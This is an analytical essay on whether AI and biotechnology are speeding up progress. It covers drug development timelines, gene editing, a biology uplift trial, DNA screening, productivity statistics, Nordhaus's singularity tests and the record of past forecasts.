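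Scannell and his colleagues suggested four causes. New drugs have to beat all the old ones, many of which are now cheap and good. Regulators become more cautious after each scandal. Companies tended to respond to competition by adding staff and spending. And the industry relied too heavily on testing huge numbers of molecules against single proteins, which is a poor guide to whether a drug will help a person. AI might help with the last problem, but new drugs would still have to beat the old ones.

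The decline seems to have stopped around 2010. *Breaking Eroom's Law*, a 2020 paper by Scannell and other researchers, found that the number of new drugs per dollar had begun to rise. The FDA, the American drug regulator, approved about 23 new drugs a year in 2001–2010 and about 50 a year in 2018–2024. Industry spending has also grown a lot, so approvals per dollar have risen much less than total approvals. About half of recent approvals are for rare-disease drugs, which often need smaller trials and treat fewer people.

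Cheap sequencing probably helped end Eroom's law. Eric Minikel and colleagues found in 2024 that a drug was 2.6 times as likely to succeed in trials if human genetic evidence linked its target to the disease. This may be the clearest way faster laboratory tools have improved medicine, but the effect took more than a decade to show up in the figures. The recovery from Eroom's law also began well before modern AI, so it can't be evidence that AI has sped up medicine.

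### Eleven years of development

Suppose a medicine takes 11 years to develop, with four years of laboratory work and seven years of trials and regulatory review. If AI makes the laboratory work ten times faster, that work takes 0.4 years and the total falls only to 7.4 years. By the weak-link formula, the whole process is about 1.5 times as fast, and even instant laboratory work would leave seven years of trials and review.

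Seven years is generous to AI. An industry analysis of drugs in trials between 2011 and 2020, led by the trade group BIO, found that successful ones took 10.5 years on average from the first trial to approval. It also found that most drugs fail:

| Stage | Average length | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I, mainly safety | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase II, first real test of benefit | 3.6 years | 29% |
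| Phase III, large trials | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | 91% |

Multiplying the four shares gives 7.9%, so about one drug in thirteen that enters trials reaches patients. AI could therefore help a great deal by choosing better drugs, even if it didn't shorten any trials. If twice as many drugs succeeded, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines, though patients wouldn't see the extra ones for years because each trial would still take as long.

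There are early signs that AI could help more drugs reach patients. Jayatunga and colleagues found in 2024 that 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules had succeeded in Phase I, well above the usual rate, and 4 of 10 had succeeded in Phase II. If AI could achieve both rates consistently, and success rates in later stages stayed the same, about 18% of drugs entering trials would reach patients, more than double the present share. But with only ten molecules, the true Phase II rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%, a range that includes the usual 29%. Phase I mostly tests whether a molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, which AI can help with even without any special insight into disease.

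The most closely watched result comes from rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target and design the molecule. In a Phase II trial of 71 patients in China, published in 2025, the 18 patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while the 17 on a placebo lost 20. This is encouraging because patients with the disease normally get worse. But the trial was designed mainly to test safety, the groups were small, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that kills over years. Many drugs with Phase II results this good have gone on to fail in Phase III.

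Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, got further. Its owner, Takeda, announced at the end of 2025 that it had succeeded in Phase III trials. Its designers relied heavily on physics simulations as well as machine learning, so whether it counts as an AI drug depends partly on the definition. In the same year Recursion, one of the best-known AI drug companies, dropped its leading candidate for a disease of blood vessels in the brain because longer follow-up did not confirm early signs of benefit. By the end of 2025, regulators had not approved any drug that AI had designed from the start.

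### From an edited gene to a patient

Gene editing went from discovery to patients at about the usual speed. Researchers showed in 2012 that they could program CRISPR to cut chosen DNA. British regulators approved the first medicine based on it, Casgevy, in November 2023, and the FDA followed in December. Casgevy treats sickle cell disease, in which misshapen blood cells block small vessels and cause intense pain. In the main trial, 29 of 31 patients went at least a year without a severe pain crisis.

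The treatment is among the best in modern medicine, but very few people have had it. Doctors have to remove a patient's blood stem cells, send them away for editing, destroy the remaining ones with chemotherapy and put the edited cells back. It costs $2.2 million in the United States. About a year after approval, Vertex, which sells the treatment, reported that only around 50 patients had begun cell collection. Millions of people have the disease, mostly in Africa, where few hospitals could offer such a treatment at any price.

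A treatment reached one baby in Philadelphia much faster. KJ Muldoon was born in 2024 with a mutation that stopped his liver from clearing ammonia, which can damage the brain or kill. Within about six months, a team led by Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas and Kiran Musunuru designed a gene editor for his particular mutation, tested it and got permission to use it. He had his first dose in February 2025. Afterwards he could eat more protein and needed less medicine, but with only one patient and no comparison group, researchers can't tell exactly how much the editor helped.

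The team could move this quickly because most of the treatment already existed. Fatty particles carry the editor to the liver, and a short guide molecule directs it to the right place in the DNA. For the next patient with a different mutation, researchers could keep nearly everything and change mainly the guide. In November 2025, two FDA leaders proposed a way to approve treatments like this based on results in a few patients and a convincing biological explanation. If regulators approve the method once instead of each version separately, treatments for many rare diseases would skip the slow steps. The approach is much less promising for common illnesses such as heart disease, which have many causes, and for organs harder to reach than the liver.

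### Can trials be shortened?

Optimists reply that a fixed seven years of trials is the wrong assumption. Amodei makes this argument in the essay that predicts a tenfold speed-up in biology. He thinks trials are slow partly because most drugs barely work, so it takes many patients to tell whether they work at all. A standard rule for comparing two groups is that each one needs about

n = 16 / d²

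patients, where d is the drug's effect, measured in standard deviations (the typical spread between patients). A weak drug with an effect of 0.2 needs about 400 patients per group. A strong one with an effect of 0.8 needs 25. If AI produces drugs that work four times as well, trials can be one sixteenth of the size, and hospitals can recruit the patients much sooner.

The pandemic showed how much of the usual delay is avoidable. Scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and Britain authorised a vaccine less than 11 months later, after a trial with over 40,000 participants. The previous record for a vaccine was about four years. Companies overlapped the stages of testing and built factories before they knew whether the vaccine worked, because governments had agreed to cover much of the loss if it didn't. In the same year, the British RECOVERY trial used simple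 paperwork and ordinary hospitals to show in about three months that a cheap steroid, dexamethasone, saved lives.

Covid vaccines were unusually easy to test, though, because so many people were catching the disease that researchers could see within months whether a vaccine prevented it. A drug meant to prevent dementia in healthy 60-year-olds can't show its benefit that fast, however well it works.

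For slow diseases, researchers can measure an early sign instead, such as the amount of virus in the blood of people with HIV. This works when the sign predicts how patients will do. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, which seemed certain to save lives. When a large trial compared two of the drugs with a placebo, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs. AI may find better early signs, but researchers will still have to follow patients for years to prove that each one predicts how they will do.

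Shorter trials would make a bigger difference than faster laboratories. In the 11-year example, faster laboratory work reduces the total to 7.4 years, and also halving the seven years of trials and review would reduce it to 3.9. To develop a medicine ten times faster overall, companies would have to complete trials and review in about eight months. That is plausible for a vaccine in an emergency and perhaps for a one-off gene edit, but not for most medicines under present rules. A moderate speed-up within ten years seems much more likely than a tenfold one, and it depends as much on regulators and hospitals as on AI.

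### Harm doesn't wait for a trial

Ord and Suleyman claim that a dangerous threshold is near. Anyone who wants to misuse biology can ignore regulators, so their claim depends on the early steps of the chain, where progress has been fastest. It also depends on whether AI can replace the practical skill that has so far kept most people from making a pathogen.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the best direct test. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Over about eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the novices attempted laboratory tasks that resemble parts of the work of making a virus. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual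 tasks, but not by enough to rule out chance.

This is reassuring about the models of the time, because they already did very well in written tests of laboratory knowledge. Reading good advice evidently didn't give people manual skill or teach them to notice when something had gone wrong. But the percentages represent only four successes in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, a trial of this size would miss even a doubling of the success rate more than half the time. Across all the tasks combined, the researchers' best estimate was that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

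The bigger limitation is that the models were more than a year old by December 2026, and newer ones are much better at long, complicated tasks and at working from images. People have also had more practice using them. Nobody has published a similar trial with 2026 models, so the result can't show that current ones are safe. The trial also didn't test people who already have some training, whom AI might help more. AI laboratories release new models every few months, and a trial like this takes most of a year to plan, run and publish, so the evidence will always be somewhat out of date unless such trials run continuously.

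Checks on who can buy DNA would help however good AI models become. An open letter in June 2026 addressed DNA synthesis screening. A company that screens compares each order with a list of dangerous sequences and makes sure that the customer has a legitimate reason to buy it. AI has made dangerous sequences harder to detect. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software failed to recognise many of them. The software's developers then improved it, and it caught nearly all of the designs most likely to work.

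Screening is also a commercial burden for DNA suppliers, many of which already struggle to make money. Checking orders adds staff costs and may drive away customers who dislike the delay. If screening is voluntary, the least careful suppliers have an advantage, and a person with bad intentions needs to find only one of them. This is a good argument for legally requiring every supplier to screen, whether or not biotechnology as a whole is speeding up.

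## Are the economy and daily life changing faster than before?

The economist Robert Gordon thinks American life changed more between 1870 and 1970 than in any period since, including the age of the computer. In 1870 a typical family carried water in pails, burned wood or coal for heat, scrubbed clothes by hand, used an outhouse and travelled by horse. A century later most homes had running water, a flush toilet, central heating, a refrigerator, a washing machine and a television, and far fewer babies died. Gordon (2018) adds in *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation* that many of these changes could happen only once. Indoor temperatures used to alternate between hot and cold; now they are roughly constant and can't get much steadier. Travel sped up from the horse and sail of 1820 to the Boeing 707 of 1958, and ordinary airliners have got no faster since.

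Paul Krugman wrote in 2011 that American kitchens had hardly changed since 1957. The economist Noah Smith replies in Noahpinion's *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* with a list that includes countertop microwaves, food processors and induction stoves. These are real improvements, but the fair comparison is with the 54 years before 1957. In 1903 very few American kitchens had electricity, let alone a refrigerator.

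In 2012 Gordon asked readers whether they would rather give up everything invented since 2002, or running water and indoor toilets. Most people would presumably keep the plumbing. However, the question compares ten years of inventions with plumbing that took most of a century to reach every home. It also measures how valuable inventions are, not how fast life is changing.

### Output per hour

Gordon's broader evidence is labour productivity, the value of output per hour of work. The table adds the latest official figures to his.

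| Period | Part of the American economy | Growth per year | Years to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920–1970 | All of it | 2.82% | 25 |
| 1970–2006 | All of it | 1.75% | 40 |
| 2006–2016 | All of it | 0.97% | 72 |
| 2007–2019 | Businesses except farms | 1.5% | 47 |
| 2019–2026 | Businesses except farms | 2.2% | 32 |

Productivity tends to grow faster for businesses than for the whole economy, so the bottom two rows don't continue the same series. They do show that productivity growth has sped up since 2019, though probably not to the pace of 1920–1970.

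Computers sped up productivity growth for only one decade. Productivity grew by 2.38% a year from 1996 to 2006, compared with 1.5% in the 26 years before and 0.93% in the decade after. Gordon thinks the gains ended because offices had by then finished replacing typewriters, card catalogues and paper forms. Electricity and the internal combustion engine had changed nearly every kind of work and kept productivity growing fast for five decades. Computers did much less for construction, mining, teaching or nursing.

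Productivity growth has slowed in Western Europe as well as in the United States. Western Europe's rate fell from 4.76% a year in 1950–1970 to 0.55% in 2006–2016, though some of the early growth was recovery from the war. Yet the United States issued 28% more patents in 2016 than in 2006, so Gordon concludes that the typical invention now raises productivity less than it used to.

The newest figures look better, with US output per hour growing at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). But quarterly growth varies a lot, and growth over the whole year was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The average since the end of 2019 is more informative. It is 0.7 points a year above the old rate, which over nearly seven years adds up to about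 5% more output per hour.

Even that average is uncertain. In March the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate for the period from 2.0% to 2.2% a year, mainly because people had worked fewer hours in 2024 and 2025 than it had thought.

### How much of the pickup is AI

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, gives the most optimistic interpretation. He estimates that productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade, and thinks companies have started to "harvest" what they invested in AI, according to Fortune (2026). He also says that confirming a trend will take several more periods of similar growth.

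Productivity sped up before most people had heard of generative AI, which weakens this view. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that the pickup probably has older causes and that AI's effect on national productivity is still small. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all, but Carollo and colleagues expect its effect on productivity to become large and last for years.

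Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, guesses that AI has added perhaps half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. That would be about a tenth of the extra 5%. Furman expects AI to help raise productivity growth from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, is gloomier. He told 冯 in July, before the strong third quarter, that the growth of 2024 and 2025 didn't come from total factor productivity, the part that more equipment can't explain, and that this part had turned negative in 2026.

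AI has had a clearer effect on spending than on productivity, though the two are easy to confuse. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that building data centres has raised American output by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported. Rising share prices, which make people feel richer and spend more, bring the total to about 0.6%. This boost would have happened even if AI turned out to be useless, and much of it could disappear if share prices fell. Furman calls the signs of a productivity gain "debatable and not large".

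### What the statistics leave out

The economic historian Joel Mokyr thinks productivity figures are a poor measure of technological progress. In *The Past and the Future of Innovation* (2017), he argues that economists designed measures such as GDP for a "wheat-and-steel economy", whereas services now make up 70 to 80% of output. If a light bulb gets much better but its price stays the same, statisticians have to estimate the improvement, and they often underestimate it. They may record nothing for a free service. Mokyr thinks the error grows as new products arrive faster. He considers Gordon's descriptions of changing households much better evidence about innovation than Gordon's numbers.

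The Adam Smith Institute's *We don’t believe the productivity numbers about AI* applies this argument to AI, using an example from Facebook. The company once said that a couple of hundred engineers ran the free calls on Messenger and WhatsApp, which about four billion people use. National statistics include the engineers' hours but not the calls, so the service counts as a fall in productivity. A few hundred engineers are far too few to move a national average, but the example matters because nobody records the benefit to users.

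Gordon has a good reply, at least for the years up to 2016. Productivity growth fell after 1970, rose after 1996 and fell again after 2006, while statisticians' methods changed fairly little. For measurement errors to explain that pattern, they would have had to grow, shrink and then grow again.

The errors also seem too small to explain the slowdown. Annual growth was 1.45 percentage points lower after 2006. According to Gordon, most of the estimates that the economist Chad Syverson reviewed imply that the uncounted value of free services and new devices accounts for less than 0.1 points of this drop, though one plausible method gives 0.6. David Byrne and colleagues found that correcting the prices of computer equipment makes the slowdown about 0.3 points larger. GDP also left out much of the value of older inventions such as antibiotics and running water, so counting everything in both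 periods would probably widen the gap in growth between them.

This argument is inconclusive for AI because the data end before chatbots existed. A free chatbot that gives decent legal advice may reduce measured output if people stop paying lawyers. One way to measure the value of a free service is to ask people how much money they would want in return for giving it up for a month. Brynjolfsson's laboratory is working on a version of GDP that includes this value.

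Mokyr has also made a bolder prediction, that technology could soon change life as much as it has in the 150 years since the American Civil War. Gordon calculated that for this to happen within 50 years, productivity would have to grow by 6% a year, about three times the average since 1865. If measured growth stays near 2%, Mokyr can be right only if the official figures miss most of the actual growth.

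### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize for his work on climate and economic growth, worked out what should appear in economic statistics before a "singularity", by which he meant growth above 20% a year. His model starts from a standard equation:

growth of output = α · (growth of capital) + (1 − α) · (growth of labour)

Here α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and capital is measured by how much machines can do. If machines can easily replace workers, α rises as machines improve. If capital grows by 10% a year and the workforce doesn't grow, output grows by 4% a year when α is 0.4 and by 8% when it is 0.8. The extra output pays for more machines, so capital also grows faster. If machines can't easily replace workers, α falls instead, and output growth slows towards the growth rate of the workforce.

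The elasticity of substitution here measures how easily machines can replace workers. Jones and Tonetti use the same kind of measure for tasks, and the dividing line is again 1. In Nordhaus's main example, the elasticity is 1.25 and machines improve by 10% a year. Hanson notes in *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, that economic growth then accelerates even though the rate of innovation stays constant. Growth takes about 70 years to become explosive in the simulation.

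The 2015 version of Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* concluded that "the Singularity is not near". A forum post, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, summarises the six main tests in the version published in 2021. Two of the six trends were moving towards a singularity. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* has since updated some of the tests and rates how unusual each indicator is. The last column gives its ratings from July 2026.

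| What should happen before a singularity | What Nordhaus found | Stanford's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | Slowing down | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income heads towards 100% | Rising, but about a century away | Strong evidence |
| Computers and software become most of the capital stock | Rising, but over a century away | Mild to strong |
| Capital becomes very cheap | Falling slowly, except for computers | Not included |
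| Capital grows faster than output | Growing slightly slower | Dropped |
| Wages grow faster and faster | Slowing down | Not included |

Stanford dropped the ratio of capital to output as a test because it could move in either direction. The ratio might rise at first if data centres multiply before they produce much, but it would eventually fall in an automated economy as each machine produced more.

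Of the 12 indicators on Stanford's full list, two show strong evidence, four show mild evidence and six are neutral. An indicator is rated "mild" if it is higher than in 80% of simulations in which nothing special happens, and "strong" if it is higher than in 95%. If the 12 indicators were unrelated, two or three would reach at least "mild" by luck. Six did, but this comparison overstates the evidence because the indicators are related. The simulations also hold each indicator at its 2010 level, so a trend that has simply kept rising since then counts as evidence. Both "strong" results arose this way, since capital's share of income and the share of software and research in the capital stock were rising long before generative AI.

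The rating for real interest rates went from neutral in an earlier edition to mild in July. Real rates should rise if people expect to be much richer soon, because they then see less need to save. Furman's analysis suggests a more ordinary reason for the rise, that AI spending has pushed up demand in an economy already at full employment. The lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation, and Phil Trammell, one of its economists, finds "little evidence for a rapid wave of automation" in the data.

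American workers' share of output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share passes 80%. If capital receives the remaining 47% now and its share rises by half a percentage point a year, the rate Nordhaus measured, it will reach 80% in 66 years.

Such a calculation is reliable only if the trend continues at the same pace, and people who expect a tipping point think it won't. One commenter on the forum post objects that Nordhaus relies on a small amount of fairly short-term data and a very particular model of technological change. Nordhaus's tests would detect a gradual approach to a tipping point well, but they would give little warning if AI suddenly became able to replace most workers. They would still show whether AI had begun to replace them.

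### Counting users

People who claim that AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology usually compare how long each took to reach half the population. The table uses American census figures for the older technologies and surveys by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming for generative AI.

| Technology | Starting point | When half had it | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | First call, 1876 | Households, about 1946 | 70 |
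| Electricity | Edison's first central station, 1882 | Households, about 1925 | 43 |
| Internet | Opening to commercial traffic, 1995 | Households, 2001 | 6 |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, 2022 | Adults under 65, by 2025 | 3 |

The comparison depends on when one starts counting. Counting from 1969, when the first computers joined the network that became the internet, would make the internet's adoption time 32 years instead of 6. The definitions of a user differ even more. Someone who has asked a chatbot a few questions counts as having adopted AI, whereas a home with electricity was wired for it and used it every night.

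Cost also affects how quickly a technology spreads. Families had to pay for wiring and a monthly telephone line, and the share of homes with a telephone fell during the Depression. Generative AI reached people who already had a phone and an internet connection, and the basic version was free. So the shrinking numbers in the last column are good evidence that new technology now reaches people faster, but, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, reaching people is different from changing how they work.

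### Jobs and discoveries

If technology were transforming work faster than before, people should be moving between occupations faster. David Deming, Christopher Ong and Lawrence Summers tested this with American data going back to 1880, by adding up how much each occupation's share of employment rose or fell. These shares changed less from 1990 to 2017 than in any other period they measured. No shift in those years was as large as the decline of farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and less than 5% by 1970. They also found signs that change has sped up again recently.

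Their measure misses changes within a job. A secretary in 2017 had the same title as one in 1980 but did quite different work. David Autor and colleagues came closer to measuring content by looking for new specialities in census lists of job titles. They found that about 60% of workers in 2018 did kinds of work that didn't exist in 1940. That is a lot of change, but over 78 years it is compatible with a steady pace.

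Science may have slowed by one much-discussed measure. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk published a study in *Nature* of 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They assumed that a disruptive paper makes its predecessors obsolete, so later authors cite it without citing the work it built on. Their index for a paper is

(A − B) / (A + B + C)

where A is the number of later papers that cite only this paper, B is the number that cite both it and its sources, and C is the number that cite only its sources. It runs from −1 to 1. The average fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 for papers, and by about 80 to 90% between 1980 and 2010 for patents.

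Vincent Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that much of this decline comes from gaps in the databases. Suppose A is 10, B is 5 and C is 5, so the index is 0.25. If the database is missing the paper's list of sources, all 15 papers that cite it seem to do so without citing its sources, and the index becomes 1. Old papers are missing their lists more often, so they look more disruptive than they were. Other critics point out that reference lists have grown longer, which makes later authors more likely to also cite one of a paper's sources. Park and his colleagues replied that the decline remains after they account for missing lists, and the dispute continues.

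Even if they are right, their result is about the average paper. They also found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed roughly constant, because total output grew so much. This would mean that science has kept a steady pace but has needed more and more research to do so, much as Bloom and his colleagues found for computer chips. The data stop in 2010, so they can't show how AI has affected research.

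### More code, few more releases

AI can increase activity much more than results. In 2026, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. The weak-link formula can produce the same pattern. If writing code takes 36% of the time needed for a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, the whole release becomes only 1.3 times as fast. Programmers may also be producing more code than a release needs.

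In McKinsey's survey of companies, the share of large firms that were extending their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, but the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on profit stayed at 37%. Profit is an imperfect test, though, because competition can lead firms to pass the gains to customers as lower prices.

冯 reports that Furman divides firms into three groups, which may explain why average productivity gains are disappointing even though AI is capable. Some firms have become less productive for now because they pay staff to work out how to use AI and have little to show for it. Most barely use it. Perhaps 10% have learned how to use it and gained a lot. If he is right, the average should rise as other firms copy the successful ones, even if AI models stop improving.

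### How long the lag could be

Electricity took four decades to show up clearly in American productivity. Computers took about three decades if counted from the mainframes of the 1960s, or about 15 years from the spread of personal computers after 1980 to the boom that began in 1996. If AI takes between 15 and 40 years from ChatGPT's release in 2022, its effect will show up clearly between 2037 and 2062. Both dates could easily be too late, because firms can start using AI without rewiring a building or buying a computer for every desk. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, expects no effect in the data until companies stop using AI mainly to cut costs and start building with it, a pattern factory owners also experienced with electric motors.

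A lag also makes flat figures weak evidence about what comes next. Furman's half a point since 2019 is less than 0.1 points a year, and the March revision alone was 0.2 points. If AI added 0.1 points to growth this year and its contribution doubled every year, the effect would be almost impossible to detect for the first two or three years, but it would reach 0.8 points in the fourth year and 6.4 in the seventh. The present figures rule out explosive growth today, since nobody could overlook an economy growing by 20% a year, but they can't show whether growth has begun to accelerate towards such a rate.

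AI could also improve dramatically inside a few companies without affecting these figures. If it did, and productivity stayed flat for years, the reason might be that other firms were slow to reorganise, that some necessary work still needed people, that users were getting the benefits free of charge, or that AI was worse at real jobs than its test scores suggested.

Data on individual firms could help separate these explanations. If slow reorganisation is the problem, firms that have already rebuilt their work around AI should be pulling far ahead of their competitors, and their number should be growing. If people are still the bottleneck, even those firms should show only moderate gains. Large benefits to users would appear in surveys of what people would pay to keep their AI tools, even if output per hour barely rose.

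## What past predictions and our place in history should count for

For more than a century, people have predicted that technology was about to bring greater change than ever before, and most of the dates they gave have passed without it happening. It would also be an extraordinary coincidence if ours, of all the generations there will ever be, were the one that decides the long-run future. Both are reasons to doubt that we are at a turning point before looking at data on current AI or biotechnology.

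### Dates that came and went

The American historian Henry Adams noted in 1904 that the world's coal output had doubled about every ten years since 1840. As Fisher and Severini recount, he turned this into a "Law of Acceleration" for technology, and later for thought itself. In 1909 he divided history into phases, each lasting the square root of the number of years in the one before. A mechanical phase of 300 years, starting in 1600, would be followed by an electrical phase of about 17 years and a final phase of about four. Thought would then reach its limit in 1921. With a mechanical phase of 400 years, the limit would come around 2025.

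The method could hardly have worked, because the square root of a period depends on the unit. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so Adams's 17 years become five if one counts in months. The coal trend also failed, since output grew a little over tenfold from 1900 to 2025 and would have grown nearly 6,000-fold if it had kept doubling every ten years.

Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) argued that change was coming so fast that it would disorient millions of people, much as culture shock disorients travellers. He divided the past 50,000 years into about 800 lifetimes and pointed out that most of the goods in daily use had appeared in the last one. He was right that people would struggle with too much information, but he also repeated predictions of undersea settlements and of cloned people within about 15 years. His timing was also unlucky, since 1970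 is when Gordon's century of rapid change ends and American productivity growth slows.

Forecasts from that period did much better on computers than on anything else. The economist John Kay describes a report from the mid-1960s in which the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, predicted mobile phones, fax machines and large-scale data processing by 2000. It also predicted personal flying platforms, space colonies, artificial moons to light cities, and drugs that make losing weight painless. Effective weight-loss drugs arrived about twenty years later than predicted.

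In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil made many predictions for specific years. He expected that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking to a computer, and the economy would have grown continuously for a decade. He later graded his predictions for 2009 as 86% correct. Volunteers organised by the researcher Stuart Armstrong judged more than half of his predictions for 2019 to be plainly wrong. His best-known forecasts are still open. He expects a machine to pass for human in a demanding conversation test by 2029, and humans and machines to merge in the mid-2040s. In 1999 the 2029 date seemed absurdly early to many experts, but some forecasters now expect AI to take over AI research before then.

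In biology, the most famous promises date from June 2000, when President Clinton announced the first draft of the human genome and said it would transform medicine for nearly every disease. Francis Collins, who led the public project, expected treatment to be completely transformed within 15 to 20 years. Ten years later he wrote that the effect on medical practice had so far been modest. By 2020, patients had gained targeted cancer drugs and safer prenatal tests, but doctors still treated most common diseases much as they had before.

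Predictions about AI have an even worse reputation. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an unsigned website, collects the failures, including these:

| Who and when | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1958 | A computer is world chess champion within 10 years | It took 39 |
| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Machines can do any work a person can within 20 years | Not by 1985 |
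| I. J. Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine before 2000, more likely than not | Not by 2000 |
| Marvin Minsky, 1970 | A machine as intelligent as an average person in 3 to 8 years | Not by 1978 |
| Hans Moravec, 1988 | Computers with humanlike abilities around 2010 | Not by 2010 |

These were not cranks. Simon, Newell and Minsky all won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, so expertise was no protection.

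### What a bad record is worth

A list of failures can't show how often such predictions fail, because it leaves out the successes. And if the predicted event can happen only once, every prediction that comes due before it happens is a failure. The table above would look the same today whether machines become able to do any human work in 2030 or never do. The record is good evidence against the methods people used, such as extending a curve for coal, but it barely helps anyone judge whether machines will reach that point in 2030 or 2130.

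Even after a long run of failed predictions, the next one could come true. A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough idea of the chance. If something has failed in all n attempts so far, the chance that it succeeds next time is 1/(n + 2). After ten failures that is one in twelve, or about 8%, which few people would ignore for something this large. The figure isn't a serious estimate for AI, because the rule assumes that we know nothing else and that all the attempts are alike.

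The record does show that an announcement of an imminent break is weak evidence by itself. Suppose prominent people announce one in 90% of the decades just before a break and in 60% of all other decades. An announcement is then only 1.5 times as likely when a break is coming as when it isn't. This ratio, called a Bayes factor, is so small that the announcement should hardly change anyone's mind.

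How well past forecasts score also depends heavily on how strictly one grades them. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five high-profile predictions by September and marked four as missed. One was Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by the end of 2025. In June 2026 he wrote that AI produced most of the code at major AI companies, so his forecast was too early, but it was much closer than the prediction of artificial moons. Lateness matters much more to an investor or a legislator than to someone who wants to know whether the event will happen at all.

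### Surprises in the other direction

Experts have also failed to foresee changes that were only years away. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, and two years later the brothers flew. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed power from atoms as moonshine. The first nuclear reactor ran nine years later. People remember these stories because they are striking, so they are no fairer a sample than a website of failed predictions.

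A more systematic comparison comes from Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared what several groups had predicted with the last 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, were the furthest behind, along with the general public. AI experts did better but were still too slow. Some examples:

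| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on a test of competitive programming at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | About 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
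| Large effects on GDP and employment by now | None (most forecasters) | None |

Mathematics produced the biggest surprise. In December 2024, over 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. A year later, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that its median expert saw a 60% chance of AI solving such a problem, or substantially helping to, by 2040. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which still has to survive checking, came in 2026. One early event doesn't refute a forecast of 60% by 2040, or Todd's forecast of 7% by the end of 2027, but a whole set of misses is harder to explain as chance.

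But the misses are not independent, because one mistake affected many of the answers. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he and others often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, and their guesses were too low on nearly everything. Todd's other error was to count percentage points instead of doublings. The test was also short, at 18 months.

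Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months took six to 18 months. That rule fits the recent record better than either trusting or dismissing their predictions. But it comes from a period of unusually quick progress, and it shouldn't be used to forecast what will happen to society as a whole.

The last row of the table suggests a pattern found in much of this history. Forecasters recently underestimated how well AI systems would do on tests but were about right that AI would barely affect the economy. Clinton, Collins and Toffler overestimated how quickly tools would change life outside the laboratory. How we correct for past errors should therefore depend on what someone is predicting. We should be a little readier to believe predictions of startling test results, and warier of predicted dates for when new technologies will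 transform medicine or work.

### What forecasters expected in late 2026

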